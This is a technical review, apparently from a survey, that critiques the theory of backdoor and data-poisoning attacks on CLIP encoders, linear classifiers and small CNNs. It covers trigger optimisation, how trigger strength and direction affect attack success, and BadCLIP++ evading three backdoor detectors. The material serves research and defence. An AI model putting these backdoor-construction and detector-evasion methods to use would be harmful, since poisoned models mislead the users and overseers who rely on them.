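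Even this weaker result requires the loss to reach zero, which is doubtful because the attacker minimises a sum of losses, and minimising the sum needn't bring any single loss to zero. The proof leaves out a term that pulls triggered images towards text descriptions of the target. CLIP's image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) attributes this modality gap to CLIP's training loss. Pulling triggered images towards text could therefore pull them away from the target's images.

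### When clean and backdoor gradients agree

The gradient theorem addresses whether training on clean data weakens the backdoor. The clean loss is CLIP's ordinary loss on image-text pairs. The backdoor loss is the same loss computed on triggered images paired with text about the target. If the gradients of the two losses have a positive inner product, a small enough gradient descent step on the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss.

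Let $u=\mu_t-\mu_{\neg t}$ be the vector from the centroid of the other classes to that of the target class. Its length is the centroid gap. Let $\Delta=\bar v-\mu_t$ be the remaining offset of the triggered centroid. Liang and colleagues define the gradient with respect to the embeddings as $u$ for the clean loss and $u+\Delta$ for the backdoor loss. (With these signs, descent would push the target class towards the others, but reversing both signs leaves the inner product unchanged.)

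A matrix $J$ describes how the embeddings respond to changes in the model's parameters. By the chain rule, the parameter gradients are $J^\top u$ and $J^\top(u+\Delta)$. Write $K=JJ^\top$, with smallest and largest eigenvalues $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$. Then

$$\langle J^\top u,\;J^\top(u+\Delta)\rangle=u^\top Ku+u^\top K\Delta\;\ge\;\sigma_{\min}\lVert u\rVert^2-\sigma_{\max}\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert .$$

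If the offset is at most $\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is positive whenever

$$\lVert u\rVert>\kappa\,\varepsilon,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}} .$$

The condition number $\kappa$ is 1 if changes in the parameters move embeddings equally easily in every direction, and large if moving them in some directions is much harder. If the centroid gap is 1 and the offset is at most 0.1, the theorem requires $\kappa$ to be below 10.

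This condition is stricter than necessary. The proof takes the worst case for $u^\top Ku$ and for $u^\top K\Delta$ separately, although the same $u$ can't produce both. Kantorovich's inequality gives the weaker condition $\lVert u\rVert>\frac{\kappa+1}{2\sqrt\kappa}\,\varepsilon$, which would allow $\kappa$ to be as high as about 398 in the example.

It's unclear whether a real encoder meets either limit, because none of the three experiments that Liang and colleagues use to check their theory measures $\kappa$. *IsoCLIP* (2026) reports that the last linear map in CLIP's image encoder gives a few directions far more weight than the rest. This suggests a large $\kappa$, although $K$ also depends on all the other parameters. *IsoCLIP* also shows that photographs of different bird species have fairly similar embeddings in CLIP, so a centroid gap of 1 may be optimistic.

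### Gaps between the theorem and real training

The embedding gradients in the theorem are definitions, and CLIP's loss gives something different. For an image embedding $z$ of length one and text embeddings $t_j$, also of length one, the derivation in *IsoCLIP* implies that the image-to-text half of the loss has the gradient

$$\frac1\tau\sum_j(p_j-y_j)\big[t_j-(z\cdot t_j)\,z\big].$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to caption $j$, $y_j$ is 1 for the correct caption and 0 for the others, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a constant. Among the wrong captions, those with the highest probability have the most weight. The formula contains no image centroid.

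If the modality gap offset every class's text embedding from its image centroid by the same vector, the offset would cancel in the theorem's gradients, because the weights $p_j-y_j$ add up to zero. But the theorem needs differences between text embeddings to be parallel to differences between image centroids, which Liang and colleagues don't show.

The theorem also subtracts the same centroid $\mu_{\neg t}$ in both gradients, but the most likely wrong captions may differ between clean and triggered images. In the main experiments, where the target is a banana, they might describe other fruit for a genuine banana and cats for a triggered picture of a cat. Most images in an ordinary clean batch don't show the target class, and $u$ doesn't describe their gradients.

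Another simplification is the use of one matrix $J$ for both clean and triggered images. They activate the network differently, so the correct inner product involves $J_{\text{clean}}J_{\text{trig}}^\top$, which can reverse the result. Suppose that an embedding is a single number $z=aq_1+bq_2$, with input features $q_1$ and $q_2$ and parameters $a=1$ and $b=1.5$, and that the clean and backdoor losses both fall as $z$ rises. A clean target image with features $(1,0)$ and a triggered image with features $(-0.5,1)$ both have the embedding $z=1$, so the offset $\Delta$ is zero, and $\kappa$ is 1. Clean training that raises $a$ to 1.1 still weakens the backdoor, because it raises the clean embedding to 1.1 but lowers the triggered one to 0.95.

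This matters in practice if the network learns the backdoor as a separate task. More generally, the positions of embeddings can be a poor guide to how a network responds to changes. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compared 26 image encoders on a test of whether they track which features belong to which object. Standard statistics of the embeddings didn't predict the results, but a measure based on derivatives did, with a correlation of 0.69. This evidence is indirect because the derivatives were with respect to the input, not the parameters.

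The three results also don't fit together as the proof requires. The contraction and centroid results concern the original encoder, which stays fixed while the attacker adjusts the pattern. The gradient theorem applies later, after poisoned training has changed the encoder. Its proof cites the contraction result to argue that the cluster of clean target images shrinks, but clean embeddings don't move in a fixed encoder.

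### From gradients to fine-tuning

Suppose that the gradients do agree. For a step of size $\eta$ along the clean fine-tuning gradient $g_{\text{ft}}$, Liang and colleagues bound the change in the backdoor loss by

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\le-\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{bd}}\rVert\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert\cos\theta+\tfrac12\,c\,\eta^2\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2,$$

where $g_{\text{bd}}$ is the backdoor gradient, $\theta$ the angle between the two gradients and $c$ an upper limit on the curvature of the backdoor loss. The bound rules out an increase if

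$$\eta\le\frac{2\,\lVert g_{\text{bd}}\rVert\cos\theta}{c\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert}.$$

The cosine has to be strictly positive. If it is zero, no step is small enough for the guarantee.

The guaranteed step appears to be tiny in their experiments. They report a mean cosine of 0.035 and a largest curvature of $1.6\times10^5$, so if the two gradients have equal length, the guarantee covers steps up to about $4.4\times10^{-7}$. Their plain fine-tuning defence used a learning rate of $4.5\times10^{-6}$, about ten times as large, although the comparison is rough because the optimiser rescales its steps. The backdoor still kept a success rate of 99.99% through ten passes over the clean data, so the guarantee probably isn't the main reason it survived.

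Liang and colleagues argue that another loss term in the poisoned training keeps the curvature low. The term is one minus the cosine between the embeddings of a triggered image and its caption, and they prove that its curvature is at most a constant $C$ times its value. But if the angle between the two embeddings is $\omega$, the value is $1-\cos\omega$ and the second derivative is $\cos\omega$. $C$ must therefore be at least 199 at an angle of 0.1 radians and almost 20,000 at 0.01 radians. No finite $C$ works at perfect alignment, where the value is 0 and the second derivative is 1. They avoid this in the proof by assuming that the error terms flatten out as they shrink, which this loss doesn't do in terms of the angle. Low curvature in this term also wouldn't guarantee low curvature in the backdoor loss, which the bound requires.

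The abstract describes the result as a non-increasing upper bound on the attack success rate, but the inequality bounds the backdoor loss. An upper bound on the success rate wouldn't show that the backdoor persists. A lower average loss doesn't guarantee a higher success rate either. For example, if there are two classes and two triggered images have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.51 for the target class, both attacks succeed. If those probabilities change to 0.99 and 0.49, the average logarithmic loss falls from 0.45 to 0.36, but the success rate drops from 100% to 50%.

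The bound also covers only one step of fine-tuning, which takes thousands. *BadGCL* (2026), which studies models for graph data, instead tracks the gap between the backdoor and clean losses throughout training. This gap changes slowly as long as the gradients of the two losses stay close. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) had already used gradient alignment to bound the backdoor loss of a fine-tuned language model when Liang and colleagues called their proof that the gradients agree the first of its kind.

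### Testing the theory on trained models

The most direct test compares clean and backdoor gradients in trained models. Liang and colleagues included only training steps where the triggered centroid was close enough to the target centroid. BadCLIP, their earlier attack, lacks the two losses on the cluster and its centre.

| Model | Mean cosine | Lower quartile | Median | Batches with a positive cosine |
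|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 0.035 | −0.107 | 0.052 | 75.0% |
| BadCLIP++ after clean fine-tuning | 0.045 | −0.043 | 0.058 | 92.2% |
| BadCLIP | −0.001 | −0.116 | −0.002 | 42.2% |
| BadCLIP after clean fine-tuning | −0.008 | −0.112 | −0.006 | 39.1% |

The difference is in the predicted direction, but the agreement is weak. A cosine of 0.035 is an angle of 88 degrees, so the gradients are nearly perpendicular. The theorem's conditions did not hold in every batch, because they guarantee a positive cosine and a quarter of the cosines were not positive.

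The second row of the table can't be entirely right, because the lower quartile can't be negative if 92.2% of the cosines are positive. The two figures may come from different sets of batches. The shares are all multiples of 1/64 after rounding, which suggests there were 64 batches. If so, judging by the quartiles, the mean for BadCLIP++ is only about 1.3 standard errors above zero. The difference in the share of positive cosines is better evidence than the difference in the means.

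Gradients don't seem to need to agree for a backdoor to persist, either. BadCLIP's gradients didn't agree on average, yet plain fine-tuning lowered its success rate only from 98.8% to 92.5%.

An experiment that adds the losses one at a time gives better evidence that the geometry matters. CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes on clean pairs, reduced attack success from 63.2% to 24.0% when the attack used neither loss, from 84.3% to 55.1% with the centroid loss, and from 91.8% to 66.2% with both. The share of attack success that survived the defence rose from 38% to 65% to 72%. The stronger attacks also started from a higher success rate, which may account for some of the improvement. Success stayed near 100% only after Liang and colleagues added the training term on image-caption alignment, which the contraction and centroid results don't cover.

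For the contraction result, Liang and colleagues compare areas in t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional points in two dimensions and keep neighbours together where possible. An ellipse fitted to the triggered cluster had an area of 4,586 for BadCLIP and 3,300 for BadCLIP++. The smallest convex outline around the cluster had an area of 397 for BadCLIP and 299 for BadCLIP++. Clean images rank differently on the two measures. They had the largest ellipse, at 8,448, but their outline, at 327, was smaller than BadCLIP's.

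Areas in such plots are not evidence of a cluster's true size. For each point $i$, t-SNE converts the distances $d_{ij}$ to the other points into weights

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)},$$

and chooses the scale $\sigma_i$ separately for each point. Multiplying all the distances by a constant changes only the scales. Adding a constant to all the squared distances multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this to prove that data with strongly or barely separated clusters can produce exactly the same plots. Their theorem concerns a whole dataset, but the separate scales also tend to even out differences in density between clusters in the same plot. Computing the cluster radius in the full embedding space would have been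 a more direct test.

Liang and colleagues also compare centroids after projecting the embeddings onto directions that describe clean images. In this projection, the BadCLIP++ centroid lies closer to the clean banana centroid than BadCLIP's does. This check has a similar weakness, because projection can hide any offset outside those directions, and triggers often move embeddings in directions along which clean images hardly vary.

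The curvature measurement is more convincing. The largest curvature of the backdoor loss was $1.6\times10^5$ for BadCLIP++ and $3.3\times10^5$ for BadCLIP. A backdoor with a flatter loss can survive larger fine-tuning steps, but halving the curvature only doubles the limit on step size.

Three detectors of backdoored models also missed most of the models attacked with BadCLIP++. DECREE flagged 10% of them, SEER 20% and MM-BD 30%, compared with 0%, 10% and 10% of clean models. For models backdoored with BadNets patches, the rates were 80%, 60% and 50%. All the rates are multiples of 10%, so each group may have had as few as ten models, and a difference of 10 points could be a single model. The results suggest that the attack is hard to detect, but they don't test the three theorems.

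### Descent on the shared pattern

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, analyse the step that the contraction result leaves out, which is descent on the shared pattern itself. Their method, Eminence, blends the pattern with each image,

$$T(x)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha p,$$

and limits the size of every entry of $p$. The loss $L(p)$ is the mean squared distance between pairs of triggered embeddings, which for a large set is almost exactly twice $L_{\text{cluster}}$.

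Their smoothness lemma limits how fast the gradient of this loss can change. If the distance between two embeddings is never more than $\Lambda$ times the distance between the inputs, the lemma gives

$$\lVert\nabla L(p)-\nabla L(p')\rVert\le4\alpha^2\Lambda^2\,\lVert p-p'\rVert .$$

From this they derive a convergence result for descent with step size $1/(4\alpha^2\Lambda^2)$. After $K$ steps,

$$\min_{k<K}\lVert\nabla L(p_k)\rVert^2\le\frac{8\alpha^2\Lambda^2}{K}\big[L(p_0)-L^\star\big],$$

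where $L^\star$ is the lowest loss that any allowed pattern can reach. Halving the guaranteed gradient takes four times as many steps. This is much slower than the fixed factor per step in the result of Liang and colleagues, but it concerns the pattern that the attacker can actually change.

The lemma doesn't follow from its assumption, however. A limit on how fast the embeddings change isn't a limit on how fast their derivatives change. Take two "images" that are the single numbers 1 and 3, let the encoder be a ReLU, and set $\alpha=\tfrac12$. The loss is then

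$$L(p)=\begin{cases}1 & p\ge-1,\\[2pt]\big(\tfrac{3+p}{2}\big)^2 & -3\le p\le-1,\\[2pt]0 & p\le-3.\end{cases}$$

Here the gradient drops from 0.995 to 0 between $p=-1.01$ and $p=-0.99$, but the lemma, with $\Lambda=1$, would allow a change of at most 0.02. Networks with ReLU activations have many such kinks. For a smooth encoder, a corrected version of the lemma holds with the constant $8\alpha^2(\Lambda^2+RM)$, where $R$ bounds the length of the embeddings and $M$ bounds the encoder's second derivatives. The rate of $1/K$ still holds in that case, but $M$ could be very large in a deep network.

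The limit on the pattern's size requires another correction. Suppose $p$ has to stay between −2 and 2. Descent from $-1.5$ moves to $-2$ in one step and stays there because of the limit. The gradient at that point stays at 0.5, which contradicts the stated convergence result. The proof uses the full gradient where it should use the distance moved in a step divided by the step size. With this change and the corrected constant, the convergence result holds.

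Even then, it only shows that the optimisation converges, not that the loss becomes small. If the same example starts at $p=0$, the gradient is zero, so the pattern never moves and the loss stays at 1, although a pattern of $-3$ would reduce it to 0 if the limit allowed it. When a loss isn't convex, a point with a small gradient can be a plateau, a saddle or a poor local minimum. Feng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that finitely many steps produce a pattern close to the best one, and they need this to show that the cluster is small. That conclusion would follow from an extra condition, such as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum, but the example violates that condition. A defender who searches for an unknown trigger by descent faces the same difficulty.

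### A cluster between the classes

While BadCLIP++ aims for the centroid of the target class, Feng and colleagues expect the triggered cluster to lie in a sparsely populated region between classes. For two classes with centroids $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, they define this region as a band of points $z$ with

$$\Big|\Big\langle z-\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2},\;\mu_1-\mu_2\Big\rangle\Big|\le w .$$

The band contains points that are almost equally far from both centroids. In the first section's example, with centroids at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, the band with $w=2$ is the vertical strip between $z_1=-0.5$ and $z_1=0.5$. The strip extends indefinitely up and down, so it includes points far from both classes. The middle of the band is the decision boundary only if the classifier always chooses the nearest centroid, which is approximately true after neural collapse but not in general.

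They then prove that if the centre of the triggered cluster lies within a distance $b$ of the midplane between every pair of class centroids, and the cluster has radius $r$, then every triggered embedding lies within $b+r$ of all these midplanes. The proof uses the triangle inequality and doesn't need their further assumption that the class centroids point in different directions. The interesting claim is that the cluster's centre lies between the classes, and they assume this rather than prove it.

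Feng and colleagues argue that optimising the pattern on images from many classes keeps the cluster of triggered embeddings from leaning towards any one class. But the loss depends only on the differences between these embeddings, so shifting the whole cluster doesn't change it. If the cluster collapses to a single point, the loss is zero whether that point is the target centroid or midway between classes. BadCLIP++ and Eminence use almost the same loss to make the cluster compact, but only BadCLIP++ adds a term that determines where the cluster goes. In practice, the optimisation may still tend to place the cluster between classes. High attack success doesn't confirm this, because the model could learn to assign the target label to a cluster almost anywhere.

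A small loss doesn't guarantee a small radius either, since the loss is an average. For $B$ images and a loss of $\varepsilon$, the radius $r$ is at most $\sqrt{(B-1)\varepsilon/2}$. With 101 images and a loss of 0.02, the root-mean-square distance between pairs is about 0.14, but the radius could be as large as 1.

A cluster between classes helps the attacker only if training on poisoned samples makes the network assign that region to the target class. Feng and colleagues prove that the attack's probability of failure falls exponentially with the number $k$ of poisoned samples, while clean accuracy falls at most in proportion to the poisoning rate. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single bowl-shaped minimum, unlike the loss of a deep network. It also assumes that each poisoned sample shifts the decision independently and, on average, in the attacker's favour. Independence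 is unlikely because the samples share a trigger and train the same network.

The exponential rate also applies only once $k$ is large enough for the combined shift to cross the band. In the proof, the shift from one poisoned sample is at most proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the size of the training set. The number of poisoned samples needed to cross a band of fixed width therefore grows in proportion to $N$. This means the theorem requires a minimum poisoning rate and doesn't show that a small, fixed number of samples is enough for a training set of any size.

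## How trigger strength and direction affect success in solvable models

A solvable model is a learning problem simple enough that the trained classifier can be calculated with a formula. Researchers can train a deep network and measure it, but they can rarely calculate its final weights in advance because those depend on the random starting point and the order of the training data. If the data follow a known distribution and the loss has a single minimum, researchers can calculate how the classifier responds to a trigger of any strength. However, the data and classifiers in solvable models are much simpler than real ones.

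### A linear classifier with a poisoned class

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A clean input is $x=y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, so the class means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The attacker poisons the training data at rate $\rho$ by taking samples from class $-1$, adding the vector $\alpha v$ and relabelling them $+1$, where $v$ is a unit vector and $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength during training.

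The classifier gives each input the score $w\cdot x$ and predicts the sign. Training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(y_i\,w\cdot x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where the second term, called regularisation, discourages large weights. The exact formulas are for the squared loss $L(t)=\tfrac12(1-t)^2$. Flynn and colleagues let the number of samples $n$ and the number of input dimensions $p$ grow together at a fixed ratio. In this limit, random differences between training sets average out, but the errors from having few samples per dimension remain. Classical theory assumes far more samples than dimensions and so misses these errors.

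The theory also assumes that the trigger is orthogonal to the class signal $\mu$ and to $\Sigma^k\mu$ for every positive integer $k$. This is reasonable for a small patch unrelated to either class, because unrelated directions in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

### Why the response rises and then falls

The response to the trigger is $h=w\cdot v$, the amount that each unit of trigger strength adds to the score. Let $m=w\cdot\mu$ be the classifier's alignment with the class signal, and suppose that the data have variance $s^2$ along $v$ and that $v$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. Setting the gradient of the training loss to zero and taking its component along $v$ gives

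$$(\lambda+\tau s^2+\tau\rho\alpha^2)\,h-\tau\rho\alpha\,m=\tau\rho\alpha .$$

The number $\tau$, between 0 and 1, corrects for limited data and doesn't depend on $\alpha$. Solving for the response,

$$h=\frac{\tau\rho\alpha\,(1+m)}{\lambda+\tau s^2+\tau\rho\alpha^2}.$$

When the trigger is weak, the $\alpha^2$ term is negligible and $h$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$. When it is strong, $h$ approaches $(1+m)/\alpha$. A poisoned sample has an average score of $\alpha h-m$, and minimizing the squared loss moves this score towards 1. Doubling $\alpha$ halves the $h$ needed to reach a score of 1, so $h$ shrinks as a strong trigger gets stronger.

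The alignment $m$ also depends on $\alpha$. Eliminating it with the matching equation along $\mu$ leaves

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2},\qquad h'(\alpha)=\frac{A(B-C\alpha^2)}{(B+C\alpha^2)^2}.$$

The response therefore has a single peak, at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$, with height $A/(2\sqrt{BC})$. If $\mu$ is also an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, with variance $s_\mu^2$, and $\ell=\lambda+\tau s_\mu^2$, the constants are

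$$A=\tau\rho\big(\ell+2\tau(1-\rho)\lVert\mu\rVert^2\big),\quad B=\big(\ell+\tau\lVert\mu\rVert^2\big)(\lambda+\tau s^2),\quad C=\tau\rho\big(\ell+\tau(1-\rho)\lVert\mu\rVert^2\big).$$

In one simulation, Flynn and colleagues use 5,000 samples in 300 dimensions, with $\lVert\mu\rVert=1$, $\rho=0.2$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $s_\mu^2=2$. The variance is 1 in every direction except $\mu$ and $v$. With $s^2=0.2$, these settings give $\tau\approx0.96$, $A\approx0.76$, $B\approx2.34$ and $C\approx0.61$, so the response peaks at a training strength of about 1.95.

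The response is a weight, and turning it into a success rate requires the strength of the trigger at test time, $\alpha_{\text{test}}$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, the attack success rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h-m}{\sigma}\right),$$

and clean accuracy is $\Phi(m/\sigma)$. The table applies the formulas to these settings.

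| Training strength | Response | Clean accuracy | Attack success, test strength 2 | Attack success, test strength equal to training strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.5% | 28% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 71.8% | 85% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 72.2% | 89% | 89% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 73.4% | 77% | 98% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 74.3% | 56% | 99% |

Because the two classes overlap heavily, 28% of class $-1$ already receives the target label when the training trigger has zero strength. The paper's title refers to the pattern in the last two columns. If the test trigger has a fixed strength, as when an attacker can only use a small sticker on a road sign, training with a much stronger trigger makes the attack worse. If the attacker uses the same strength at both stages, a stronger trigger always improves the attack in this example.

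*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) had already studied the case with no class signal and equal variance in every direction. In this case, with almost no regularisation, the 2026 formula reduces to a response of $\rho\alpha/(1+\rho\alpha^2)$, which peaks at $\alpha = 1/\sqrt\rho$. A trigger of the same strength at test time raises the score by $\rho\alpha^2/(1+\rho\alpha^2)$, which increases with $\alpha$. The 2025 formula for this score is twice as large. This looks like an error, because the formula approaches 2 for strong triggers, while the poisoned samples have the label 1.

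Poisoning more samples raises the response to a weak trigger but lowers the response to a strong one. A strong trigger's response is close to $(1+m)/\alpha$, and more poisoning lowers $m$. In the example, the effect reverses at a training strength of about 9.7.

### Clean accuracy and other losses

Flynn and colleagues also argue that clean accuracy increases with training strength. Poisoned samples come from class $-1$ but have the label $+1$, so they pull the classifier away from $\mu$. Once the trigger is strong enough to explain their labels by itself, this pull weakens and $m$ rises. The variance of the score is

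$$\sigma^2=\frac{s_\mu^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\,m^2+s^2h^2+\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is noise in the weights due to limited data. Without $\zeta$ and the trigger term, $m$ would cancel from $\Phi(m/\sigma)$ and its rise would have no effect on accuracy. For two CIFAR-10 classes, Flynn and colleagues calculate that $\zeta$ makes up about 20% of the variance and the trigger term less than 0.5%.

For the squared loss, $m$ provably rises. This doesn't guarantee higher accuracy at every strength, because the response to the trigger adds noise to clean scores. In the table, accuracy falls from 72.5% to 71.8% before it recovers. The trigger term is much larger in that example than for CIFAR-10, so the argument that a higher $m$ means higher accuracy is safer for the CIFAR-10 images.

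The response also peaks under the logistic loss, which is common in classification. Unlike the squared loss, which penalises scores above 1 as well as below, the logistic loss never penalises a high score, but its gradient fades once a sample is safely on the right side of the decision boundary. A strong trigger gets the poisoned samples there with little weight, and training then adds almost no more. Flynn and colleagues prove that the response in this case falls at least as fast as a multiple of $\log\alpha/\alpha$ for large $\alpha$, so it must have a maximum at some finite strength, though they don't prove that there is only one peak.

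### Agreement with real images

The experiments use the airplane and automobile classes of CIFAR-10, with about 9,600 training images of 3,072 pixel values each. The trigger is a small patch in the corner, 5% of the data are poisoned, and the trigger strength at test time is fixed at 0.5. Logistic regression closely followed the theoretical curves both on the real images and on artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance, which suggests the Gaussian assumption introduces little error for a linear classifier.

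A ResNet-18 trained on the same classes showed the same patterns over 25 runs. Its clean accuracy rose with training strength, while its attack success rate peaked and then declined. The agreement is only qualitative, because the theory has no formula for a network that learns its own features. A deep network could produce a similar peak for another reason, such as learning to recognise a strong patch and ignore a faint one.

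### Error bounds as the data grow

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds for any learning method, whereas the peak concerns one kind of classifier. The bounds depend on how well the method learns the poisoned data. The input can be an image or an embedding. The attacker picks a share $\rho$ of the samples at random, shifts each by a fixed trigger $\eta$ and gives it the target label. The attacker uses the same trigger at test time.

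The bounds concern risk, the average loss from the gap between the model's estimated class probabilities and the ideal ones. On triggered inputs, the ideal is complete certainty in the target class. Let $r_n$ be the model's risk on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a clean input lies at least $\lVert\eta\rVert/4$ from its class mean along the trigger's direction, taking the larger value of the two classes. For squared error and similar losses, the bounds are

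$$r_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{r_n+K\varepsilon}{1-\rho},\qquad r_{\text{triggered}}\le\frac{r_n+K\varepsilon}{\rho},$$

with a constant $K$ that depends on the loss. They require the trigger to be at least four times as long as the component of the difference between the class means along it, which is automatic for an orthogonal trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the factor in front is about 1.01 for clean inputs and 100 for triggered ones.

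More data reduces $r_n$ but leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged. For a smooth relationship between inputs and labels, the usual rate for $r_n$ under squared error is $n^{-2/(p+2)}$. In two dimensions, four times as much data halves $r_n$. In a 512-dimensional embedding, halving $r_n$ would take $2^{257}$ times as much data, so the rate is of little use for understanding real networks unless the data have a much simpler structure.

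Matching lower bounds show that, for Gaussian data and a fixed trigger, the risk never reaches zero, because some clean inputs lie where triggered ones do and no amount of data would let a model tell them apart. The attack can still succeed, since a model that gives the target class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 still predicts that class.

The length a trigger needs depends on its direction. For a trigger of length 4, $\varepsilon$ is 0.32 if the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the trigger, but only 0.046 if the standard deviation is 0.5. Wang, Xian and colleagues conclude that the best trigger direction for Gaussian data is the one with the smallest variance, although they show only that it gives the best bounds on the risk, not the lowest risk. Flynn and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the response of their linear classifier. In the earlier example, raising the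 variance along the trigger from 0.2 to 1.8 lowers the peak response from 0.32 to 0.18 and moves the peak from a strength of 1.95 to 3.5. Their ResNet-18 was also most vulnerable along directions in which the images vary little.

In a simulation by Wang, Xian and colleagues, errors on triggered inputs were lowest when the trigger pointed along the low-variance axis. That axis was also at right angles to the difference between the classes, so either property could explain the result.

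Wang, Xian and colleagues call an attack successful if the poisoned model's risks on clean and triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as a clean model's risk. If the trigger's length is fixed, the error it adds eventually dominates as the clean error shrinks. For Gaussian data, the length must therefore grow like $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples. Going from a thousand samples to a million multiplies the required length by only 1.41.

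If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, their theorem implies that a trigger of any length in that direction can succeed. They offer this as an explanation for invisible triggers, but the result depends on the learner. With $s^2=0$ in the earlier example of a regularised linear classifier, a trigger of strength 0.1 adds less than 0.005 to the score, which is too little to change most predictions. The theorem assumes that the learner's risk on the poisoned data keeps shrinking as fast as a clean model's would, and fixed regularisation prevents this in a linear classifier.

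Their measurements on real networks used the same trigger in training and at test time. On CIFAR-10, raising the pixel value of a patch from 1 to 30 increased attack success from 51% to 99% and clean accuracy from 82% to 93%. This is consistent with the peak that Flynn and colleagues found, since Flynn's group kept the test trigger fixed.

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the 2024 bounds. With a single poisoned sample, the factor $1/\rho$ becomes $n$, so the bound on triggered inputs can become useless. The definition of success also allows the triggered risk to be any constant multiple of the clean risk. They prove that one sample can suffice for linear models and ReLU networks, even if the attacker sees none of the other training data. However, the poisoned sample may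 have to be far larger than any clean one, and they don't study whether a defender would notice it.

Convergence in these bounds means that the poisoned model's risk approaches a limit as the training set grows, for a trigger chosen beforehand. In the contraction results for optimised triggers, the model stays fixed and the trigger pattern changes from step to step. Neither kind of convergence implies the other, because a search can converge to a pattern that still overlaps with clean data, and an unoptimised trigger can have a risk that shrinks quickly.

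### Which pattern a small network learns first

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) follows the training of a two-layer network. Each image is a set of patches. One patch contains one of $K$ features that indicate the class, and the others contain noise. In the dirty-label attack, the trigger $v$ replaces a background patch in $n_p$ of the $n$ training images. The network compares every patch with its filters, applies a nonlinear function to the results and sums the outputs. Only the filters change during training.

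Let $g$ be the overlap between a filter and the trigger. The nonlinear function is cubic near zero, so its slope is proportional to $g^2$. Early in training, apart from constants,

$$\frac{dg}{dt}\approx\frac{n_p}{n}\lVert v\rVert^2g^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{g(t)}\approx\frac{1}{g(0)}-\frac{n_p}{n}\lVert v\rVert^2\,t .$$

The overlap grows slowly at first and then shoots up when the right-hand side nears zero. It starts at about $\sigma_0\lVert v\rVert$, where $\sigma_0$ is the scale of the random initial weights. The same calculation applies to a feature $u$, which appears in about $n/K$ images, so the two learning times are

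$$T_v\approx\frac{n}{n_p\,\sigma_0\lVert v\rVert^3},\qquad T_u\approx\frac{K}{\sigma_0\lVert u\rVert^3},\qquad \frac{T_u}{T_v}\approx K\,\frac{n_p}{n}\left(\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)^3 .$$

With ten features and 5% of the images poisoned, a trigger as long as a feature gives a ratio of 0.5, so the network learns the features first. Doubling the trigger's length raises the ratio to 4, and the network learns the trigger first. A triggered image still contains its original feature, so the attack works only if the trigger outweighs that feature. Li and Liu prove that the trigger continues to outweigh the features later in training.

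Their main theorem is that, with high probability, the trained network has both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. It requires the trigger and all the features to be orthogonal, the poisoned share to be small, and $n_p\lVert v\rVert^2$ to be much larger than $n/K$. It also requires $nP^2K$ to be much smaller than $\sqrt d$, where $P$ is the number of patches and $d$ is the number of values in each. With 10,000 images, four patches and two features, each patch would need far more than 100 billion values. No real image dataset comes close to these conditions, so the theorem is best read as an account of the mechanism.

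Experiments support the predicted order of learning. When Li and Liu trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster than the loss on clean ones during the first five passes through the data.

On handwritten digits, attack success depended more on the number of poisoned samples than on their share. With 120 poisoned samples, it was 86% for a training set of 4,000 and 84% for one of 6,000. With 160, it was 96% for a training set of 4,000 and 99% for one of 8,000. These results may still be consistent with the formula for $T_v$, which contains the share $n_p/n$, because a larger training set usually means more training steps in each pass, which would offset the slower learning per step. The smallest training set, of 2,000, didn't fit the pattern, as even 200 poisoned samples gave only 69%.

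## Detecting poisoned data and triggered inputs from their embeddings

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute the backdoor direction, but can still look for signs of it. Before deploying a model, the defender can train a network on the suspect data and check whether any class's samples fall into two groups. After deployment, the defender can examine each input as it arrives.

### Clustering the samples of each class

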